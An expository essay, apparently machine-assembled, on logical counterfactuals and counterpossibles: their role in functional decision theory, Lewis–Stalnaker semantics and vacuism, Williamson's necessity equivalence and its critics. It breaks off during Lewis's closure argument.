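# Logical Counterfactuals in Decision Theory: What to Hold Fixed When a Supposition Is Impossible

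## Counterfactuals whose antecedent could not be true

A logical counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if something that contradicts logic or mathematics were true, as in "if this theorem were false, that one would be false too". Such conditionals arise in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it, when the agent is a computer program whose code determines what it will do. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the simplest case, in which a deterministic decision procedure, one that always returns the same output for the same input, runs inside a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, which raises the question of what would happen if it selected a different one. Soares and Fallenstein grant that this question looks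 ill-defined, but a procedure that has to choose must still address it.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses f for the function that the agent computes and x for the problem it faces. The agent considers what would happen if f(x) = c, when in fact f(x) = b. Suppose a toy program for routing a delivery van returns "tunnel" if the order number is prime and "bridge" if it is not. Given order number 91, it returns "bridge", because 91 = 7 × 13. The same program could have returned "tunnel" for the same order number only if 91 had been prime, which is impossible. A realistic program would weigh tolls and travel times over millions of steps, but its output would still follow from its code and its input, and the claim that it returns something else would still be mathematically false. Supposing that the program had returned the other action therefore resembles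 supposing that a theorem is false.

A theory of choice cannot drop such suppositions. An agent that picks the best of several actions has to compare what each would lead to, including those it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, therefore treat the rival formulations of decision theory as different ways of formalizing counterfactual reasoning.

### The closest-worlds account

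A counterfactual has the form "if A were so, B would be so", in symbols A □→ B, where A is the antecedent and B the consequent. It differs from the indicative conditional "if A is so, B is so". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses a well-worn pair to show the difference:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

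We can accept the indicative "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did" because somebody killed Kennedy. The counterfactual "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have" requires more, such as a second assassin standing by, and it is false if the killer acted alone. The two forms also behave differently after a speaker has denied the antecedent. "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" is acceptable English, but "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced" is not. An agent that already knows it will not take an action therefore needs the counterfactual form to consider what would happen if it did. Despite the name, a counterfactual can have a true antecedent. A doctor can say "if she were depressed, that would explain her silence" and leave open that she is.

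Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed the account from which most later work starts. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by how closely they resemble the actual world. A □→ B is true if and only if B is true at all the closest possible worlds where A is true.

A dry match lies unused in an ordinary room. "If Ann had struck this match, it would have lit" is true on this account because the worlds that depart least from the actual one while containing Ann's strike still contain the oxygen and the dry match head, and there the match lights. Worlds where she strikes it in a room without oxygen are farther away, so they do not make the conditional false. They do matter for "if Ann had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit", which is false. Adding information to an antecedent can thus turn a true counterfactual into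 a false one, as it does in ordinary speech, and the account was built to capture this.

If A is impossible, A is true at no possible world, so the set of closest possible worlds at which A is true is empty. A □→ B is false only if that set contains a world at which B is false. Hence A □→ B is true for any B, and so is A □→ not-B. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* compares this to a claim about the zebras in his office. There are none, so it is vacuously true that all of them are wearing pants. Lewis accepted that such counterfactuals are all true. In a passage Kocurek quotes, he wrote that one may shrug at a supposition one cannot really entertain and reply, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

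Philosophers call a counterfactual with a metaphysically impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Metaphysical possibility is the widest objective kind of possibility, so something metaphysically impossible could not have been true under any circumstances. Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true, and non-vacuism is the view that some are true and others false.

Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* derives vacuism without ranking worlds by closeness, so vacuism does not depend on that ranking. In the derivation, |A| is the set of possible worlds at which A is true.

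1. The set of worlds at which A □→ B is true depends only on |A| and |B|.
2. More narrowly, it depends only on |A| and on the overlap of |A| with |B|. The conditional concerns what would hold if A held, so it should not matter whether B is true at worlds where A is false.
3. If A is impossible, |A| is empty, and so is the overlap, whatever B may be. All counterpossibles are therefore true at exactly the same worlds.
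4. A □→ A is true at every world, for any A, because its consequent only repeats its antecedent.
5. When A is impossible, A □→ A is itself a counterpossible. It is true at every world, so by step 3 all the others are too.

Anyone who holds that some counterpossibles are false has to reject one of these assumptions. They usually reject the first, that only possible worlds affect what a sentence contributes to a conditional.

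The reason for wanting one is that some counterpossibles sound plainly false. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, that is, constructed with ruler and compass a square equal in area to a given circle. Later mathematicians proved that nobody can. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, made a secret success by Hobbes into the standard example, and Williamson states it as a pair:

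- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, children lying ill in the South American mountains would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, children lying ill in the South American mountains would not have cared.

Almost everyone's first reaction is that only the second is true. The children could not have known about a secret piece of geometry thousands of miles away, and they had more urgent things to care about. On the closest-worlds account both are true, without contradiction. A □→ B and A □→ not-B exclude each other only when A is possible, because B and not-B would then have to be true together at the closest worlds. Philosophers disagree about whether the first reaction is good evidence. Williamson counts it as evidence that argument may overturn, while non-vacuists take it at face value.

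By the same result, "if f(91) had been 'tunnel', the van would have arrived early" and "if f(91) had been 'tunnel', the van would have arrived late" are both true. An agent that compared its routes by collecting true counterfactuals of this kind would therefore learn nothing about the tunnel.

### Kinds of impossibility

Antecedents can be impossible for different reasons. Some contradict logic, such as "if it were raining and not raining". Others contradict mathematics, as the suppositions about Hobbes and the number 91 do. Still others contradict a constitutive fact, which is a fact about what a thing is. For example, gold has atomic number 79, and a metal with another atomic number would not be gold. Whales are by nature mammals, so Williamson's opening example, "if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is", is also a counterpossible. So is the claim that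 if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is. Kocurek calls such cases "metaphysical" and gives the example "if water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, it is debated whether logical, mathematical and metaphysical necessity coincide across all possible worlds. The derivation of vacuism does not depend on the answer, because it requires only an antecedent that is true at no possible world. On the usual view, the supposition that a theorem is false and the supposition that a whale is a fish both qualify.

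We can be certain that an antecedent is false even though it could have been true. Williamson's example is "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished". Nobody who considers the antecedent can doubt that it is false, since considering it is thinking. But the universe could have stayed lifeless for ever, so there are possible worlds where nothing ever thinks. Science does not flourish at the closest of them, so the counterfactual is false.

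Conversely, a statement can be impossible without anyone knowing it. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes that an agent should choose the output that would be best for its decision algorithm to have, relies on this point. Mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either that claim or its negation is likely a contradiction, and the paper concludes that the difficulty with counterpossibles is technical rather than philosophical. The comparison does not fully support this conclusion, because it fits a program that is still calculating and for which, as far as it knows, "tunnel" is still possible. It does not obviously fit an agent or an observer who has already worked out the agent's output and so is no longer uncertain.

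Soares and Fallenstein give a closer example. When they wrote, nobody had settled whether P = NP, roughly the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They suggest that if P = NP, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That conditional would still seem right even if someone proved that P ≠ NP, making its antecedent a known mathematical falsehood. But in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so we cannot use deduction alone to favour "the cryptography would fail" over "the cryptography would hold".

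Physically impossible antecedents cause less trouble. Nothing can travel faster than light under the actual laws of nature, but on the usual view those laws could have been different. The antecedent "something had traveled faster than light" is therefore true at some possible worlds, so the closest-worlds account still applies. Kocurek calls such counterfactuals "counterlegals" and sets them aside for this reason.

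### Rigid designators

Whether a supposition is impossible sometimes depends on how its words refer. Saul Kripke calls an expression a rigid designator if it denotes the same thing at every possible world where it denotes anything. "Hobbes" is a rigid designator, but "the author of *Leviathan*" is not, because somebody else might have written the book. So "if the author of *Leviathan* had not been Hobbes" describes a possibility, while "if Hobbes had not been Hobbes" does not. On the standard view, an identity between rigid names for different things is also impossible, so there is no world at which Plato is Socrates. "Water" similarly denotes the same substance from world to world, so water could not have been hydrogen peroxide, although the liquid in a particular glass could have been.

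The same ambiguity affects suppositions about programs. If "f" rigidly names the function that returns "bridge" for 91, the supposition that f(91) had been "tunnel" is impossible. If "f" means "the function that the van's computer runs", the supposition is possible, because the dispatcher could have installed another program. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that an agent faces a counterpossible only on the rigid reading. He adds that this reading is relevant only to an agent that is certain which function represents its decision-making, which few people are, though a program with access to its own source code might be. A third supposition, that a hardware fault made the van's computer print "tunnel", is also possible, and it leaves f(91) unchanged.

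### Goodman's problem

Even when an antecedent is possible, we have to decide what else to hold fixed, a difficulty Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. Ann's striking a match does not by itself imply that the match lights. That conclusion also needs laws of nature and background facts (the match is dry, there is oxygen, the wind is low, the surface is rough enough). We can't use every true fact as background, because it is also true that the match did not light. If we hold that fact fixed along with the other background facts except the match's dryness, we conclude that the match would have been wet if Ann had struck it.

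The natural repair is to keep only the facts that would still have held if Ann had struck the match. But this is circular, because the repair relies on a counterfactual, and the list of background facts was supposed to explain counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on counterfactuals gives a further case that makes the problem clearer. Suppose that the person with the match is determined to prevent a fire and will strike only a wet match. The match is in fact dry, and its dryness, the other background facts and the strike still imply that it lights. Yet "if the match had been struck, it would have lit" now seems false, since the person would have struck the match only if it were wet. The appeal to laws raises a second circularity, because one popular way to distinguish a law from an accidental regularity is that laws support counterfactuals.

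Ranking worlds by closeness settles which inferences are valid, but it does not answer Goodman, because it leaves open which respects of resemblance count in a particular case. That choice can change which counterfactual seems true, as in W. V. Quine's example of Julius Caesar in command in the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if we hold the weapons of 1950 fixed, and catapults if we hold his own weapons fixed. Quine took such pairs of counterfactuals as a reason to doubt that the world determines which one is true. Lewis drew the milder conclusion that conversational context, including the speaker's purposes, helps to select the relevant worlds.

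We can tell a consistent story in which Ann struck her match by dropping the facts that she did not strike it and that it did not light, while keeping the match dry and the oxygen in the room. We cannot do the same for the van's program returning "tunnel", because its text, the order number, the definition of a prime and the equation 7 × 13 = 91 jointly imply "bridge". Anyone who supposes that the same program returned "tunnel" for the same number must give up the equation or the definition, or accept a contradiction, and any of these changes may spread to every other calculation that uses it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would violate by returning something other than what it returns, and how the violation would affect other logical statements. They add that it is not clear whether these questions are meaningful.

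## Williamson's rule that constitutive facts are held fixed

Goodman's problem is to say which facts we may keep when we suppose something false. Williamson (2007), in *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals*, starts from the observation that people usually make this choice well without a theory. He describes how we judge ordinary counterfactuals and argues that the same procedure can tell us what is metaphysically necessary. This requires the procedure to hold some facts fixed under every supposition, even one that denies them. He thinks that it does, and that these include constitutive facts such as gold's having atomic number 79.

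### Developing a supposition

In Williamson's main example, a walker in the mountains watches the sun melt the ice on a slope. Rocks come loose and crash down, and one slides into a bush. The natural way to work out where it would have ended without the bush is to picture the slope with the bush gone and imagine the rock sliding and bouncing on into the lake. The walker now knows that if the bush had not been there, the rock would have ended in the lake. She could check by tearing out the bush and rolling similar rocks down the slope, but she knows the answer without doing so.

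The walker could also imagine the rock rising into the air or sticking to the slope. She doesn't, because her view of the rock and the slope and her sense of how nature works guide what she imagines. Williamson suggests that imagination by default stays as realistic as it can, apart from the change the thinker makes, here removing the bush. He admits that this does not solve Goodman's problem. The walker also knows that the rock did not go far, and the suggestion does not explain why she drops that fact instead of keeping it and imagining a second obstacle. He claims only that our way of choosing which facts to keep cannot be wildly misleading, since we plainly know many counterfactuals.

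Roughly, we evaluate a counterfactual by supposing the antecedent, adding further judgments within that supposition, and accepting the counterfactual if the consequent is among them. We can make these judgments with any ability that helps us judge ordinary sentences. Logic is enough for "if twelve people had come to the party, more than eleven would have come". To work out how Mary would react to a request to borrow her car, we keep her beliefs and desires as they were just before the request and think through what would happen next. Whether a party of twelve would have been large is a different kind of question, since twelve guests would constitute a large party rather than cause one. We answer it with the same rough judgment of size that we would use on arriving at the party.

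Rejecting a counterfactual is harder than accepting one. A consequent that has not appeared yet may appear later, so we have to judge that it would have appeared by now if it were ever going to. We may also need to develop the supposition in more than one way. Someone who supposes that a tree stood on this spot a million years ago may picture a palm, but should not conclude that the tree would have been a palm, because they could just as easily have pictured a fir.

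One principle about this procedure is purely logical. If several things would be true under a supposition, then whatever follows logically from them together would be true as well. This principle, called closure, does not allow us to add just anything we know as an extra premise. If we could, every truth we know would remain true under every supposition, and the Thames would still flow through London even on the supposition that it had never existed. We therefore have to select among the things we know, and Williamson's rule about constitutive facts governs part of the selection.

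### The necessity equivalence

Williamson proposes that we know what is metaphysically necessary through our ability to judge counterfactuals. Like critics who doubt philosophers' claims to such knowledge, he distrusts appeals to a special faculty of intuition that is useless outside philosophy. Humans evolved under no pressure to do philosophy, he observes, so our knowledge of necessity should come from some ability with everyday uses. His main argument is that every claim of necessity is logically equivalent to a counterfactual.

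Let □A mean that A is metaphysically necessary and ◊A that A is metaphysically possible. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as "it is raining and it is not raining". The plain arrow in A → B is the weakest kind of "if", which is false only when A is true and B is false. Williamson relies on two principles.

- NECESSITY: □(A → B) → (A □→ B). If A could not have been true without B, then B would have been true if A had been.
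- POSSIBILITY: (A □→ B) → (◊A → ◊B). If B would have been true if A had been, and A is possible, then B is possible too.

Both hold on the closest-worlds account. If B is true at every possible world where A is true, it is true at the closest of them. If A is true at some possible world, and B is true at the closest worlds where A is true, then B is true at some possible world.

1. □(not-A → ⊥) → (not-A □→ ⊥). This is NECESSITY, with not-A in place of A and ⊥ in place of B.
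2. □A → □(not-A → ⊥). Wherever A is true, not-A is false, and a plain conditional with a false antecedent is true. So if A is true at every possible world, not-A → ⊥ is too.
3. □A → (not-A □→ ⊥), from lines 2 and 1.
4. (not-A □→ ⊥) → (◊not-A → ◊⊥). This is POSSIBILITY, with the same replacements.
5. (◊not-A → ◊⊥) → □A. No contradiction is possible, so ◊⊥ is false. The conditional in brackets can then be true only if ◊not-A is false as well, which means that A is necessary.
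6. (not-A □→ ⊥) → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A ↔ (not-A □→ ⊥), from lines 3 and 6.

A is therefore necessary exactly when a contradiction would be true if A were false. By the same reasoning, A is possible exactly when A does not counterfactually imply a contradiction. Williamson claims only that the two sides of line 7 cannot differ in truth value, not that they mean the same. He also derives that A is necessary exactly when p □→ A is true for every p, which means that A would be true whatever were the case. A necessary truth is thus held fixed under every supposition, including the supposition that it is false.

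One half of the equivalence (lines 4 to 6) uses POSSIBILITY, and the other (lines 1 to 3) uses NECESSITY, which entails vacuism. If A is impossible, then A → B is true at every possible world for any B, so by NECESSITY A □→ B is true. Anyone who thinks that some counterpossibles are false therefore has to reject NECESSITY, and with it the step from "A is necessary" to "a contradiction would be true if A were false". Williamson defends vacuism separately, partly by arguing that the supposed examples of false counterpossibles are unconvincing once we think them through.

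### The atomic number of gold

We can derive a contradiction from some suppositions by logic alone. Williamson mentions a barber in the next village who shaves all and only those villagers who do not shave themselves. If such a barber exists and lives in the village, he shaves himself if and only if he does not. But the supposition that gold lacks atomic number 79 contradicts no law of logic, and chemists needed experiments to find out that it was false. We can derive a contradiction from it only by adding something else we know.

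If we keep the fact that gold has atomic number 79, the supposition that it does not leads to a contradiction, so by line 7 gold necessarily has atomic number 79. If we drop that fact and adjust the rest of our chemistry to fit, we can go on imagining a yellow metal that people mine and make into rings without reaching a contradiction. By the equivalence for possibility, gold could have lacked atomic number 79. The verdict therefore depends on whether we keep this one fact.

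Williamson argues that general constraints on how we develop suppositions require us to hold constitutive facts fixed, such as gold's atomic number. Knowing a fact is not enough reason to keep it. The walker knew just as well that the bush was there, but she dropped that fact when she supposed the bush away. If she had kept it, she would have reached a contradiction and concluded that the bush had to be there. The bush's position is not a constitutive fact, so the rule does not require her to keep it.

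Williamson's 2007 article leaves out a "not" when it gives the example. It derives the contradiction from the supposition that gold is the element with atomic number 79, where the sense requires "is not". His book of the same year, *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, has the same slip in its fifth chapter, as Roca-Royes (2011) notes in *Modal Knowledge and Counterfactual Knowledge*. The two texts also state the rule slightly differently. In the article, general constraints "require us" to hold constitutive facts fixed, while in the book doing so is "part of the general way we develop counterfactual suppositions". The book's wording describes what people do, so evidence about how people reason could count against it.

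Williamson needs constitutive facts to be held fixed unconditionally, whereas ordinary background facts are held fixed only by default. Schwarz, in the blog post *Williamson on modal knowledge*, points out that we hold the valley's depth fixed when we imagine the rock tumbling on down the mountain. But if we then suppose that the valley had been shallower, we give up its actual depth, and no contradiction results. The atomic number of gold, however, has to stay fixed even when we suppose that gold has a different one.

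This rule is about reasoning, whereas vacuism is a claim about truth. If vacuism were true but people dropped any fact that conflicted with what they were supposing, they would judge "If gold had lacked atomic number 79, a contradiction would have been true" to be false, even though it was true. If people followed the rule but some counterpossibles were false, they could reach a contradiction about gold, use closure to derive anything from it, and end up accepting falsehoods. Williamson needs vacuism to make the equivalence true, and he needs the rule to explain how we can apply the equivalence where logic alone does not produce the contradiction. The rule would cover the van program's answer to order number 91 only if that answer were a constitutive fact about the function f, which is a further question.

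### Knowing what is constitutive

The rule gives correct results only if we hold the right facts fixed. Roca-Royes gives the example of Humphrey, who has five fingers on his left hand. If we wrongly treated this fact as constitutive, we would find a contradiction in his having six and conclude that he could not have had six. If we failed to hold the atomic number of gold fixed, we would conclude that gold could have had a different one.

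Williamson needs to explain what entitles us to hold the atomic number fixed. Schwarz reports that when Dorothy Edgington raised this question at a workshop in Berlin, several of Williamson's supporters could not agree on an answer. Williamson cannot give the obvious answer, that we hold the number fixed because we know it is necessary, since on his account we get knowledge of necessity from the procedure itself. Nor can he define constitutive facts as the ones we happen to hold fixed, because he insists that necessity does not depend on our minds.

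Perhaps we know that the atomic number is constitutive without yet knowing that it is necessary, but Schwarz asks how we would know this. We would also have to know that getting stuck at the bush is *not* constitutive of the rock. If it were, the rock we imagine rolling into the lake would be a different, though similar, one. And knowing that a fact is constitutive would give us no reason to hold it fixed unless we also knew that constitutive facts are necessary. Our attitude to constitutive facts might instead be something less than knowledge, such as a habit. But for the procedure to yield knowledge, that attitude would still have to match the facts about necessity, and not by accident.

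Williamson considers a similar objection, that we rely on necessities we already know whenever we develop a supposition. He replies that we do not need to judge that gold necessarily has atomic number 79 before we carry that fact over into a supposition. Carrying over such facts is part of how we assess counterfactuals in general, and the judgment of necessity results from this. We can then use that judgment in developing further suppositions, so our knowledge of necessity builds up. Rusu (2025) reports in *Counterfactuals, Modal Knowledge, and Understanding* that when Paul Boghossian accused the account of circularity, Williamson answered in 2011 that he was not trying to reduce necessity to something else, so he could not be reducing it to itself.

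These replies settle the order in which the thoughts occur and show that nobody has to start with beliefs about necessity, but they do not explain why we habitually hold atomic numbers fixed. People who always held gold's colour fixed and readily varied its atomic number would judge that gold is necessarily yellow, and that judgment would also be an output of their procedure, not an input. Something other than the order of the thoughts must therefore make our habit better than theirs.

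Juhani Yli-Vakkuri has defended Williamson with a comparison to eyesight. We can see that a patch of grass is green without knowing anything about wavelengths of light, as long as our eyes respond to the right ones. Similarly, we might know that gold necessarily has atomic number 79 because we reliably hold constitutive facts fixed, whether or not we know that they are constitutive. Dohrn, who quotes this defence in *Counterfactuals and Non-Exceptionalism about Modal Knowledge*, finds the comparison incomplete in two ways. First, we understand fairly well how vision works and why evolution would have made it reliable, but we have no comparable account of the habit of holding constitutive facts fixed. Second, we do not become sensitive to light by learning facts, but nobody could hold gold's atomic number fixed without first learning some chemistry. Tuomas Tahko makes the related objection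 that we have no way to test the method, or to calibrate it in the first place.

Another defence relies on Kit Fine's argument that what is constitutive differs from what is necessary. Socrates necessarily belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates, but membership in a set seems to be no part of what Socrates is. On Fine's view, necessities follow from facts about what things are, and those facts are not themselves facts about necessity. We could then know what gold is before knowing what is necessary, which would avoid the circle. Roca-Royes accepts this but thinks it only moves the problem, because the old puzzle about how we know what is necessary was always also a puzzle about how we know what things essentially are. If we must know what things essentially are before we can judge the relevant counterfactuals, we cannot learn it by judging counterfactuals. According to Rusu, Roca-Royes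 and Tahko also conclude that someone who knows the constitutive facts can infer the necessities from them directly, without needing counterfactuals.

Roca-Royes's argument depends on her premise that we must hold constitutive facts fixed *knowledgeably*, which Yli-Vakkuri denies. If a reliable habit of holding them fixed is enough, her argument doesn't show that we need prior knowledge of essences. But a defender of the rule then has to show that the habit is reliable, and the natural evidence to examine is the ordinary reasoning that supposedly produces it.

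### Ordinary reasoning without the rule

Roca-Royes compares two rules that a person might follow. Under the first, we add the antecedent to our beliefs and change as little else as possible to keep them consistent. The second is the same except that we never give up a constitutive fact, even if keeping it leads to a contradiction. Williamson needs the second rule. Roca-Royes argues that the two rules agree about all ordinary counterfactuals. The antecedent of an ordinary counterfactual is possible, so it contradicts no constitutive fact and we never have to give one up.

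The rules differ over impossible antecedents. Roca-Royes gives the example that Queen Elizabeth II would have been a dinosaur if she had been the Trumans' daughter. This is a counterpossible if, as Kripke argued, a person could not have had different parents. Under the first rule, we give up what we know about her parents, keep what we know about human reproduction, and judge the claim false. Under the second, we keep her actual parents, reach a contradiction, and judge the claim true. Williamson supports his account with ordinary examples, but these fit both rules equally well. Roca-Royes concludes that his choice of the second rule begs the question against non-vacuists such as Nolan.

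Williamson cannot simply switch to the first rule, because combined with the equivalence it would make everything that does not contradict logic possible, including gold with a different atomic number. He could follow the first rule for ordinary counterfactuals and the second for the rest, and Roca-Royes points out that a vacuist can consistently do so. But his account was meant to show that our knowledge of necessity is a by-product of an ordinary ability, and if he used both rules this way, it would no longer be one.

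In a second paper, Roca-Royes (*Essentialist blindness would not preclude counterfactual knowledge*) imagines a person who is blind to essences. In one version she lacks the concept of an essential fact, and in another she has the concept but can never tell that an essential fact is essential. When she considers the rock, she drops the bush's presence because it conflicts with the supposition, keeps what she knows about how rocks behave on steep slopes, and correctly concludes that the rock would have reached the lake. She also knows that she would fall severely ill if she ate a death cap mushroom, and that a coin would most likely have landed heads or tails if she had flipped it. She fails with gold. If she lacks the concept of an essential fact, she drops gold's atomic number because it conflicts with the supposition, finds no contradiction, and reaches a verdict that is false on Williamson's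 view.

Williamson explains our grasp of necessity as an accidental by-product of counterfactual reasoning, which plainly helped our ancestors. But the blind person has all the counterfactual knowledge that seems useful for survival, so the usefulness of counterfactuals does not explain why we would also be disposed to hold essential facts fixed. To explain this, Williamson would have to show that our ancestors benefited from knowing some counterfactuals that the blind person cannot know, and Roca-Royes finds no such argument in his work.

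One of Roca-Royes's own examples, taken from Boris Kment, suggests that the gap may be narrower than this. If people quenched their thirst with a colourless, odourless, tasteless liquid that did not consist of hydrogen and oxygen, they would be using a liquid other than water. The antecedent is possible, and it is consistent with the fact that water is what people drink and with the fact that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, but not with both together. Kment thinks that we give up the first fact because we know that the second is essential to water. If he is right, a demand for consistency and small changes does not settle every counterfactual with a possible antecedent, and Roca-Royes's first rule also needs some ranking of facts. She allows that a blind person may be unable to evaluate the example, but it is a philosopher's example, and few people's survival has depended on judging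 it correctly.

Rusu doubts that anyone has shown which rule people follow. We plausibly always keep some background knowledge, but it is a further claim that we keep the same part of it under every supposition. He thinks this claim needs evidence about how laypeople and experts reason, and that neither Williamson nor Roca-Royes supplies enough. He also raises a difficulty from Williamson's own work on meaning, which describes a speaker called Peter who believes that "every vixen is a vixen" is true only if there is at least one vixen. Peter is wrong about the logic, but he means the same thing by "every" as the rest of us. Similarly, people could understand "necessary" and still not hold constitutive facts fixed when they reason. One community could then have several practices, and a shared understanding of the word would not show which of them tracks what is really necessary.

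### When no contradiction appears

The equivalence also yields a test for possibility. We develop the supposition that A, and if no contradiction appears after a reasonable search, we conclude that A is possible. Gregory (2016), in *Counterfactual reasoning and knowledge of possibilities*, is willing to accept Williamson's route to necessity but thinks Williamson has not justified this route to possibility.

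We often reject a counterfactual because its consequent does not emerge when we think through the supposition, and Gregory agrees that we are often right to. He asks whether the people of Rutland, a small English county, would demand to leave the United Kingdom if the North Sea rose by ten centimetres next year. We consider how slightly higher seas would affect the East Midlands and what the political mood in Rutland is. However often we repeat this, no demand for secession emerges, so we reject the counterfactual. The failure is informative here because we have considered the factors that would have produced such a demand if anything had.

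We can now suppose that more than seven million people live in Sheffield. We consider how this would affect the city's infrastructure and the rest of Yorkshire, and we find no contradiction. But these effects have no obvious bearing on the counterfactual "if more than seven million people lived in Sheffield, a contradiction would be true". By the equivalence, its truth depends only on whether so large a population is possible, which is what we were trying to find out. Our good record with cases like Rutland therefore gives us little reason to trust the same method here.

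The gold example shows how the method can go wrong. A goldsmith who has never heard of atomic numbers can suppose that gold lacks atomic number 79 without finding a contradiction. So can a chemist who knows the number but doesn't hold it fixed. Both get the same result they would get if the supposition were possible. Failure to find a contradiction is therefore good evidence of possibility only for someone who already knows the relevant constitutive facts and holds them fixed. Williamson grants part of this, since he describes the test as fallible and expects the contradiction only "if we know enough chemistry". But the test for possibility then depends on the same unexplained habit of holding constitutive facts fixed as the test for necessity.

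### Learning the constraint from ordinary cases

Dohrn tries to explain where the habit comes from. He thinks we acquire it by abduction, that is, by inferring the best explanation of our own judgments about particular counterfactuals. His example is a person's origin in a particular fertilized egg, which many philosophers regard as constitutive.

John is one year old in 2018 and is about to receive a new vaccine against a new form of meningitis. His parents remark that if he had been born before 2017, he might have caught the disease. The doctor replies that he would not have, because tests have shown that he has a rare immunity gene, which any other child of theirs would be very unlikely to have. The doctor seems to be right. Yet if the parents had said only that *a child* born to them before 2017 might have caught the disease, she would have had no reason to object.

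Dohrn compares two possible worlds. In one, the fertilized egg that John came from appears in 2016 by a small miracle. In the other, a different egg develops in 2016 and the parents call the resulting child "John". The first world cannot be closer to the actual one than the second, because then the remark about *a child* would be false too. When we speak about John, we exclude the second world because the child in it is somebody else. So we first carry over John's origin to make the supposition about him, and then look for the smallest change. The doctor can do this without an opinion about metaphysical necessity, relying on her medical knowledge and her ordinary habit of using a name for the same person throughout.

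A second kind of case changes the origin. If Mary had had her only child at a different time, it would probably have been a different child, because it would have come from a different egg or sperm. We keep a person's origin when we suppose the person is the same, and we usually get a different person when we change the origin. Dohrn argues that the best explanation of both patterns is that origins are constitutive. As we judge more cases, the pattern becomes firmer and guides our judgment of new ones. This is the calibration that Tahko found missing, and it does not start from knowledge of what is necessary.

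The first case is weaker evidence than Dohrn wants. He concedes that the immunity gene is probably not essential to John. Someone might carry over John's known traits along with his name, as we carry over Mary's desires when we imagine asking for her car. That person would agree with the doctor without having any view about fertilized eggs. The case of Mary's child is better evidence because the verdict there depends on the origin itself.

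In both cases, the antecedent is possible and does not conflict with anyone's actual origin. We can learn from them to hold an origin fixed when the supposition does not deny it, but Williamson's rule concerns suppositions that do. Dohrn recognises this and adds a test in which we suppose that Aristotle had come from a different fertilized egg. If our habit is so strong that we still hold his actual egg fixed, we end up with an Aristotle who both did and did not come from it. That would support Williamson's rule, and with it vacuism and the necessity equivalence. If we instead follow the explicit supposition, we drop the actual egg and continue with a consistent story. Then some counterpossibles are false and the equivalence fails.

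Dohrn does not predict which of these will happen. He thinks it depends on which logic of counterfactuals best systematises our judgments as a whole, including those about counterpossibles. If the equivalence fails, he proposes to look for necessities less directly. We could ask whether an Aristotle from a different egg would have been a different individual from the man who actually taught Alexander. If the answer is yes, that would be some evidence that Aristotle's origin is essential to him, though Dohrn warns that people's intuitions about such questions differ strongly.

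## Whether an impossible supposition implies everything

Dohrn's test about Aristotle's egg could show which facts people keep when they suppose something impossible, but not that they are right to keep them. If vacuism is true, anyone who drops Aristotle's actual egg, tells a consistent story and denies that a contradiction would have been true is mistaken. Vacuists defend their view with general arguments about the meaning and logic of counterfactuals, but must then explain why so many counterpossibles sound false.

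### Exchanging equivalent sentences

Williamson's derivation of vacuism from possible worlds assumed that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on the possible worlds at which its two parts are true. Williamson also gives a version that does not mention worlds. It has two premises:

- If two sentences could not differ in truth value, we can exchange one for the other inside a counterfactual without changing its truth value.
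- If a conjunction were true, each of its parts would be true.

"Hobbes squared the circle" and "the sick children cared and did not care" are both false in all possible circumstances, so they cannot differ in truth value. Exchanging them turns "if Hobbes had squared the circle, the children would have cared" into "if the children had cared and not cared, they would have cared". This second counterfactual is true because its antecedent includes its consequent, so the one about Hobbes must be true as well. The same exchange works for any impossible antecedent and any consequent.

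Non-vacuists reject the exchange. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal semantics in which a counterfactual is true at a possible world if its consequent is true at every world, possible or impossible, where the antecedent holds and other things are equal. In a very small model, the only such alternative to the actual world is an impossible world where Hobbes squares the circle and the children do not care. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, the children would have cared" is then false. The children at that world need not both care and not care, so the two impossible antecedents have different consequences.

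Williamson asks how people could have come to use a conditional that behaves so differently in the rare cases where its antecedent is impossible. His main target is Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno's 2013 theory. They rank impossible worlds by how many sentences conflict with background facts and by how many of the inferences a speaker could make a priori (without further observation) still hold there. For possible worlds, they keep Lewis's ranking by objective resemblance. But people notice no change of method when they move from an ordinary counterfactual to one about Hobbes squaring the circle.

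Berto and colleagues avoid this mismatch by describing the relevant worlds in the same way for all antecedents. They also require that a possible supposition never lead to an impossible world, so counterfactuals with possible antecedents keep their usual logic. This answers the complaint that non-vacuists must give up useful inferences. It does not fully answer Williamson's question, because the requirement itself makes conditionals with impossible antecedents behave differently.

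### Closure and the consequences of a contradiction

Lewis had a separate argument about suppositions that contradict logic. It combines closure under logical consequence with reflexivity, the principle that if A were so, A would be so. Williamson reconstructs the argument as follows.

1. Let A be a contradiction, such as "it is raining and it is not raining".
2. In classical logic, any statement C follows from A.
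3. A □→ A, by reflexivity.
4. Therefore A □→ C, by closure.

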